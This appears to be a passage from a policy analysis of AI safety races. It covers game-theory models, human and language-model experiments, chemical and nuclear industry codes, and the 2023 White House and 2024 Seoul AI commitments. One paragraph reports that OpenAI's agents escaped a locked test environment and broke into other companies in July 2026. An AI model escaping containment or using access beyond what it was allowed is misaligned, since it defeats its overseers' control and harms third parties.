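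| Developer | Rival | Developer's payoff in the round | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −c + b/2 | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −c + b/(s + 1) | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | b/2 | 2 |

In a single round, a developer earns more by working unsafely, whatever its rival does, and two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. Safety becomes worthwhile only over the whole race. The first developer to complete a set number of steps wins a large prize, which two developers split if they finish together. But a developer that always works unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that works unsafely half the time runs half that risk.

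Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 and the length at 100 steps. Two safe developers need 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 50 a round to each. Two unsafe ones finish in 67 rounds, which makes it worth 75 a round to each, and an unsafe developer that beats a safe one gets 150 a round. Adding the round payoffs, and reducing the unsafe totals by the risk of disaster, gives these averages per round:

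| | Risk of disaster 10% | Risk 60% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Both unsafe | 69.3 | 30.8 | 7.7 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 137.2 | 61 | 15.2 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, both developers do better by working unsafely, so both do. At 60 per cent, both would be better off if both worked safely, but each can raise its earnings from 51 to 61 by working unsafely while the other stays safe. At 90 per cent, a developer no longer gains by working unsafely if its rival is safe, but it still does if its rival is unsafe, so both could stay safe or both could stay unsafe.

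Han and colleagues studied which habit spreads using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something else. The habit that earns more against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe usually spreads. At 90 per cent, safe work earns an average of 25.8 against such a rival and unsafe work earns 11.5, so safety spreads without help. At 60 per cent, safe work still earns 25.8 but unsafe work earns 45.9, so unsafe work spreads.

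If the prize is large, the boundaries between the three regions lie at risks of 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or 33 and 78 per cent in this example. The middle region is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67 per cent and an assurance problem above that. With five developers, the upper boundary rises from 78 to 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer that takes the prize.

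Retaliation does not help much here. If a developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, an unsafe rival still gains a lead in the first round and keeps it to the finish. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, so firms have time to hurt an unsafe rival by retaliating. Catching an unsafe developer and taking away its income for that round does not help either, because the developer loses at most a few points while pursuing a prize worth 150 a round.

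In a very long race the prize hardly matters, and developers can instead end up more careful than is good for them. With the same payoffs and no detection, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones at any risk below 50 per cent, but starting safe and then copying the rival beats unsafe work at any risk above 25 per cent. This result depends partly on an odd feature of the model, which lets a developer that starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival earn the full unsafe income without any risk of disaster.

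### Punishing every risk

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which some developers always work safely and slow down any rival that has just worked unsafely. Punishing a rival also slows the developer that does it. A real company might punish a rival by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with it.

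Suppose a punishment cuts the offender's speed by 1 and the punisher's by 0.3. The offender then drops from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5, while the punisher drops from 1 to 0.7 and wins the race. Such punishment makes unsafe work much less common in the middle region. If the punishment instead slows both developers equally, by at least 1.5, neither ever finishes, and safe work prevails throughout the middle region.

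The same penalties do harm where the risk is low. When the risk is 10 per cent, a penalty that makes both developers work safely reduces their earnings by about a quarter, from 69.3 to 51. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation and argue against punishing all risk-taking because of it. To avoid it, a regulator would have to know how dangerous a technology is and how much time developers save by skipping safety precautions. The regulator may not find this out until the technology is widely used and has become difficult to control.

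However, the model measures the benefit to society only by the developers' earnings. If outsiders also lost as much as the developer in each disaster, the risk above which safe work is better for everyone would fall from about a third to about a sixth. Some of what the model classes as over-regulation would then be justified. Han and colleagues tested disasters that also hit the other developer, but the boundaries in a short race stayed the same, because a safe developer facing an unsafe rival earns only 0.6 a round and so has almost nothing to lose.

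Rewards avoid the harm when risk is low. In another version, some safe developers slow themselves down to help other safe developers go faster. These helpers remain rare because they lose out to safe developers that accept help and give none. In the middle region, punishment in most cases reduces unsafe work at least as much as rewards do. Han and colleagues favour rewards while the risk is unknown and strong penalties where it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

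### A penalty only for those who pledge

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) looks for a penalty that would work without anyone first identifying the region. Before the race, each of two developers may pledge to work safely in every round. If either refuses, both may work unsafely without penalty. If both pledge and one then works unsafely, either the other developer or an outside institution slows the violator down.

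The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Accepts the pledge | If the pledge stands | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe, and punishes a cheat | Unsafe |
| Keeper | Yes | Safe, but never punishes | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open racer | No | – | Unsafe |
| Always safe | No | – | Safe |

An open racer cannot exploit an enforcer or a keeper, because both of them race when they have no pledge to keep. Refusing a pledge therefore leads both developers to race unsafely, while accepting it leads both to work safely if the other side is honest. At a risk of 60 per cent, developers gain by pledging, since racing yields 30.8 and working safely yields 51. At 10 per cent, racing yields 69.3 and safe work still yields 51, so they gain by refusing. The pledge works like a code that takes effect only if everyone signs, but developers can also turn it down when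 it would not benefit them.

In the simulations where the other developer does the punishing, open racers dominate at low risk, and enforcers dominate in the lower part of the middle region. At higher risks, most developers work safely without any pledge. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares this arrangement with two others. Without penalties, unsafe work prevails in the middle region. Penalizing all unsafe work reduces it there but also suppresses useful speed at low risk. Penalizing only broken pledges greatly reduces unsafe work in the middle region without slowing development at low risk.

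The pledge would not work without the penalty. At a risk of 60 per cent, a cheat that goes unpunished earns 61 by racing against an honest partner, who earns 0.6. An enforcer that can slow the cheat by 1 while losing only 0.3 of its own speed wins the race. If punishing slows the enforcer by 1 as well, the enforcer stops, and the cheat still reaches the prize alone, though later. Some cheats then survive in the population. Keepers add to the problem because they honour the pledge but leave the punishing, and the loss of speed it brings, to the enforcers.

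Developers don't bear that burden if an outside institution does the punishing. Han and colleagues found broadly similar results under this arrangement, provided the penalty was large enough. A penalty of 1 slowed a cheating developer to half the speed of an honest one. A penalty of 0.5 slowed the cheating developer only to the honest one's speed, and reduced unsafe work in the middle region by less.

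Developers can choose whether to sign the pledge, but they face enforcement once they do. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to bind those that sign. The model therefore supports letting companies choose whether to be bound, but it gives no reason to expect them to keep unenforced promises.

It also assumes that a developer always notices its partner's cheating after one round. Suppose instead that some cheating goes undetected and that developers caught cheating earn nothing. At a risk of 60 per cent, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds about 16 per cent. At a risk of 40 per cent, the chance has to exceed 44 per cent, because cheating is less likely to cause a disaster that harms the cheating developer. A pledge on a moderately dangerous technology would therefore need better inspection than one on a very dangerous technology.

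Letting developers refuse the pledge is a weakness if outsiders also suffer. In the earlier example of harm to outsiders, both developers refuse when the risk is between about a sixth and a third, although safe work would be better for developers and outsiders as a whole. Only a rule that binds the developers without their consent would make them work safely.

Developers in the model also judge the danger better than real companies could. They copy strategies that do well on average, so a lucky run never misleads them. In a real industry, a company that had cut corners for years without a disaster would look like a success worth copying, even if its methods were very dangerous.

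The model has only two developers, and Han and colleagues left pledges among larger groups to later work. If each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a pledge that needs unanimous support, the pledge takes effect 81 per cent of the time with two developers and 59 per cent with five.

### The race with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a short version of the race online, without pledges or punishments. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. Each round had the same speeds and payoffs as the example above, with the payoffs in points. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

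Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Only the winner could then suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had always played unsafe, and half that for one who had played unsafe half the time.

| Maximum risk | Average points each if both always play safe | Average points each if both always play unsafe | Safe choices from round 2 on |
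|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 36% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 44% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 44% |

At the two higher risks, players would have earned far more if both had always played safe, yet they chose unsafe play more than half the time. The rules help to explain this, because a player whose rival is always safe can win the whole prize by playing unsafe in just one round out of nine, at a risk of only 10 per cent even in the most dangerous version.

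People did not play safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that they would. A player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, did not predict unsafe play either. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how the first players behaved. Its members played less safely than the others in a simple comparison, but 69 per cent of them were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference in play was not statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for nationality, other personal traits and the pairing of players.

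The clearest pattern, which the researchers had not set out to test, was that players were more likely to choose unsafe play if their rival had just done so. In one analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. The effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another that left out the player's first move. Each choice depends on everything that came before, so these associations do not prove that one unsafe move caused the next.

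The experiment shows that people who are not unusually drawn to risk can end up racing, and that a high personal risk may not deter them. That makes it less plausible that companies race only because their leaders are reckless. It is much weaker evidence of how often a company would cut corners. The players were individuals who had two minutes to decide, with a few pounds at stake, and they knew the exact odds. A company has to guess the risk, and it has boards, lawyers, investors and a reputation to protect. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test how people behave when one competitor endangers everyone.

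### The race with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues ran the same two-player game with seven language models (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

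The models also responded differently to risk. As the maximum risk rose from 10 to 90 per cent, unsafe play by Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 54 per cent, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12 and 15 per cent. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is also the pattern that gives two players the highest combined payoff.

Instructions had a much larger effect than any of this. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious or fond of risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because a sentence of description can change the results this much, they are poor evidence of what a real executive would do.

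Some models may not be able to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the new position after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. They did not report this test for the seven models in the main comparison.

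Races with three to five players did not clearly support the prediction that more competitors make safety harder. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition.

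Neither experiment let players sign a pledge or punish a rival for breaking one. Han and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which commitments helped people cooperate, including one by Cherry and McEvoy on environmental agreements, but those games had no race for a prize. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitments, monitoring and liability among the remedies to test next. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists which rules would steer AI companies towards safety as a question for future research.

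## Industry codes in chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical and nuclear power industries both adopted safety codes after disasters, and the codes differ in much the same way as the pledges in Han and colleagues' models. The chemical industry's code had no working penalty, whereas how well a nuclear plant follows its industry's code affects what it pays for insurance and, in the worst cases, whether it can keep running.

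### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a code called Responsible Care the next year, and American companies adopted it in 1989 through their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association. The American companies shared a bad reputation that none of them could fix alone. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

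The association's members, about 180 companies, produced most of the industry's output, and all had to adopt the code. The code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. It prescribed actions but didn't set targets for their results. The section on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

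Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one for this when King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law limited the other penalties that competitors could impose on each other.

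### Members and non-members

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the federal government. King and Lenox used ten years of these reports, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. Responsible Care included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

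Large companies, well-known companies and companies that mainly made chemicals were more likely to be members, as one would expect if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members.

After 1990, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to what was normal for their size and business. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in the yearly change. It was not statistically significant in a second analysis that compared each company with itself over time, although that analysis relied on the few companies that joined late or left early. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the code had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

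The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Most of the acceleration in cuts came from non-members, whose yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with about 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggested that non-members may have sped up because the code drew public attention to them.

They explain the members' poor showing by arguing that the code acted as a "smoke screen". Without a code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, which would help outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones. A shared code makes them look alike. After an accident or in a lawsuit, a careless member can say that it was following accepted practice. If nobody expels careless members, they get this protection without doing what the code requires. In the five-developer example, a company could free-ride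 by staying outside the code, but here the free riders are members.

The data fit this explanation without proving it. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The analysis explained only a small part of the variation in companies' progress, and it did not cover other parts of the code, such as preparing for emergencies. King and Lenox also did not find that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving.

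### Adding outside inspectors

King and Lenox concluded that a code like this may need penalties from "informed outsiders", and the programme became stricter. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) includes a reply to their work that pointed to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member had to be certified by a third party.

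Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they suggest that inspection is not enough if the standard is weak. An auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution even if the company pollutes as much as before.

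In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that a federal report credited the research with helping Responsible Care to achieve its promise. The results on certification make that claim hard to accept. King also wrote that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, which certification does not supply by itself.

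### Hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain why companies that had each behaved like an "independent barony" began to inspect one another. After an accident, the public and the government would blame nuclear power as a whole, so every operator's permission to run its plants depended on the worst operator. The 2011 Fukushima accident later supported this view, because nearly all of Japan's reactors shut down for several years afterward, including those of companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

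The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were industry employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched operators do simulator exercises. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two.

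Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade.

| Grade | Share of sites | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | About 40% | Congratulations in front of the whole conference |
| 2 | 40–50% | None at the meeting |
| 3 or 4 | 10–15% together | For a 4, the chief executive must explain the problems on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | The plant shuts down |

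The grades also affect the cost of insurance. Utilities insure their plants against damage and interruptions through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company owned by its policyholders, which charges less for plants with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had tried. At that time, the insurer could read the grades only at INPO's office. It now receives copies of the inspection reports, according to the part INPO wrote of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

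According to that report, if a member utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive approaches the utility's chief executive, then its board, and INPO can eventually suspend the utility's membership. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility does not report it, INPO makes sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, finds out.

The regulator proved essential at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where persuasion by other companies failed for years before the government closed it. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections and meetings, but was not satisfied with the response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. INPO convened an industry panel, which condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and in 1988 several top executives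 lost their jobs. According to the oil spill commission, the episode established INPO's authority in the industry.

American nuclear plants have become much safer since the 1980s, with fewer emergency shutdowns and less radiation exposure, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Every utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so nobody can repeat King and Lenox's comparison of members with non-members, and government regulation also changed after the accident. INPO also keeps its grades secret, which makes its work harder for outsiders to judge. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an inspector funded by the industry can be impartial.

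### Inspection and the regulator

INPO's inspectors have an easier job than AI inspectors would. American nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of known designs, so engineers from one plant can judge another. The oil spill commission doubted that all of this would apply to offshore drilling, where technology varies more and companies might not want competitors to see their secrets. AI developers resemble oil companies more than nuclear utilities. Their methods change quickly and are valuable secrets, so using an inspector on loan from a rival would be risky.

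Independent inspectors could avoid part of this problem. *Beyond Training* (2026), an assessment of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, finds self-regulation the weakest of four arrangements. Three of the verification methods it considers fail completely there because they need a trusted third party to vouch for the results. But it defines self-regulation as having no independent certifier, and accepts that an industry body with accredited laboratories or outside auditors could do better. The chemical industry's experience shows that auditors also need a demanding standard to check against.

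The AI industry also has no equivalent of the NRC's power to close a plant. Its nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates work on risk management. An article in Lawfare notes that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the forum, but that it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. The article proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers write binding rules for themselves under government supervision. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers are generally optimistic about adapting nuclear safety regulation to AI. Much of what they want to borrow, such as requiring developers to show in advance that risks are below a set level, comes from government regulation rather than from INPO.

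An industry body also needs some distance from lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute is the oil industry's main lobby group, and it also sets safety standards. Oil executives told the spill commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The chemical association likewise existed to protect its members from regulation. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, partly because doing so could damage its credibility.

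Even a strong regulator can come to rely too heavily on an industry's code. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC is reducing its oversight and that its chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections. INPO may have contributed to that culture, but its influence at Peach Bottom depended on a regulator willing to act.

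### Would AI developers share the blame?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies Rees's argument to AI. A disaster caused by one developer could turn the public against all of them and lead to a new "AI winter", a long collapse in the industry. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects developers to cut corners anyway, because their competitors would suffer most of the damage to the industry's reputation. Even if all developers had good intentions, having many of them decide for themselves whether a system is safe would raise the chance that one misjudges it and releases something disastrous. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum as a possible start on a solution, but far from another INPO.

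Although federal law from 1975 required every nuclear operator to contribute to the cost of a major accident at any American plant, Trout points out that the operators created no effective body to police one another until after the accident at Three Mile Island. Shared blame can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge, other plant owners pressed them to settle.

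AI already had a small-scale test in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, and later said that developers might have to pace their progress. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published plans calling for independent tests before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance. They see a common problem but are asking for an outside body to deal with it, whereas the nuclear utilities set up their own within months.

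The blame may also fall less evenly in AI. Households could not respond to Three Mile Island by buying power from a safer reactor, but a business that loses trust in one AI developer can switch to another, so a moderate accident could help the developer's rivals. Only an accident serious enough to bring restrictions on every developer, or to frighten customers away from AI, would make developers hostages of each other in Rees's sense. The argument is therefore much weaker for the smaller failures that might warn of a catastrophe than for the catastrophe itself.

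### Competition and newcomers

King and Lenox compared the two codes and noted that INPO had fewer members, that regulation limited economic competition between them, and that the NRC stood behind INPO as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Some nuclear utilities have since begun to compete for customers, and INPO reports that they still share safety information, so competition alone does not destroy this kind of code. But the utilities sell the same product, and a utility loses little if another's reactor runs more safely and would not gain a large reward by being first to build a new kind of reactor.

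Safety also saves a utility money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Olson thought large groups needed this kind of private reward for good conduct. AI developers get a similar reward for making their products more reliable, but not for the kind of restraint that matters most in a race, which is delaying a profitable model because of a danger that has not yet appeared.

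Dozens of companies are now competing to build new types of reactor, and a federal pilot programme set a goal of having some of these reactors running by 4 July 2026. In April, only one of the nine companies in the programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that businesses question any arrangement that does not directly help them make money, and that newcomers have not yet seen the savings INPO can bring.

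An accident at one of these companies would still threaten the whole industry, so their hesitation suggests that shared risk may not be enough to make newcomers join while they are racing to build. The evidence is early, since most have never built a reactor and several said they might join. In July, TerraPower, which is building a plant in Wyoming, became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO as a full member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Others may follow when they need insurance, because insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

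## The White House pledges of 2023 and the Seoul pledges of 2024

AI developers made their first joint safety promises to governments rather than to each other. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, nine of which had already signed the American pledge, made more demanding promises to the British and South Korean governments. Neither the American nor the Seoul pledge provided for inspections or penalties.

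### Eight promises to the White House

The table lists the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The last column comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence that the signatories had kept their commitments by the end of 2024.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
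|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers | 35% |
| 2. Sharing information | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 53% |
| 3. Securing model weights | Protect unreleased models from hackers and insiders | 17% or 23% |
| 4. Reports from outsiders | Reward people who find and report flaws | 34% |
| 5. Labelling | Help users tell whether sound and images come from AI | 92% |
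| 6. Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limits and suitable uses | 64% |
| 7. Research on social risks | Give priority to work on bias, privacy and similar harms | 55% |
| 8. Social challenges | Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then available, which included GPT-4. A company whose models were behind the leaders' could therefore sign and have few obligations. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to the company's own best model.

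The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the pledges. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in mid-2026.

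Any punishment for a broken promise had to come from outside the pledge. One possible source was the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's briefing, noted that the commission was already active in rulemaking and enforcement. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford pointed to negligence lawsuits. Courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do, so neglecting a precaution that most signatories adopt can count against a company. But such a lawsuit can come only after someone has been harmed. Before that, a company risked mainly its reputation, and Wildeford conceded that this pressure works only if governments and the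 public are paying attention.

### Thirty questions about sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. The commitment on social risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got a point if its own published documents, rather than news reports or leaks, showed that it had done what the phrase required.

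Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent; random scoring would have produced agreement about half the time. The whole team then settled the remaining scores. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53.3 per cent and the median 50. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with 4 points (13.3 per cent), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

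| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Not members | 10 | 40.7% |

These two gaps are largely the same, because the forum's six members are also six of the seven companies that signed first. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, below the average for the September group, so signing early did not alone go with a high score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge suited the first group's existing business better. Some later signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to guard unreleased ones required little of them.

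Securing model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model, had the lowest average score. The paper's abstract gives it as 17 per cent, with eleven companies scoring zero, but the results section gives 22.9 per cent. The figures differ because Palantir has all three points in the detailed table but is listed among the zeros in the text. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got two points each, and Amazon and Google got one each. The overall average of 53.3 per cent includes Palantir's three points and would be 52.7 per cent without them. The text also gives Scale AI one point fewer than the table does. These discrepancies don't change the ranking of the commitments or the main gaps between groups.

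### Evidence of disclosure and evidence of conduct

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept a commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could fulfil the other seven without publishing proof and still score badly. This is especially likely for the security of model weights, because a developer has strong commercial reasons to protect them and describing its defences in detail could help a thief. The low score for that commitment shows that outsiders could not check whether companies kept it, but is weak evidence that they left their models unguarded.

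The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling, but eight of them make no models that produce sound or images, so they had nothing to label. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average was about 84 per cent, still higher than for any other commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some claims earned no point. Salesforce, for example, said it kept the fourth commitment by paying people to report flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI.

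Unlike King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry, the White House study has no independent measure of what companies did and no comparison with companies that had not signed. It cannot show that the pledge changed companies' behaviour, because a high-scoring company may have been doing the same things before signing.

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. This promise was easier to check, because the government would know whether the companies had kept it. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

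### Limits that companies set for themselves

The Seoul signatories repeated most of the White House promises and added several stricter ones. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on severe risks, before the next summit, which was in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold.

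Keeping that last promise could set a company back badly in a race, but each company decides when the promise applies. The company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", tests its own models and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. A company whose model was about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, publish its reasons and still say it had kept its word.

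Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled soon after the Paris deadline, showed which of them had published a safety policy.

| Framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
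| Not published | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks in 2023, before they signed the Seoul pledge. But Wildeford, writing from Paris during the summit, reported that Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had just released their first. The timing suggests that the Seoul deadline had an effect. There is no comparable evidence for the White House pledge.

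Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original sixteen signatories in February 2025 and found that most had not fully kept their promises. The companies it said fell short included Meta and xAI, which had published documents, and Mistral, which had not.

Progress then stopped, and Zhang and colleagues still counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Mistral was a year and a half late and had the lowest overall score of the nine companies in the index. The index also has difficulty measuring conduct, since it relied on Anthropic's answers to a survey to find that Anthropic had put most of its framework into practice.

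### The Chinese signatories

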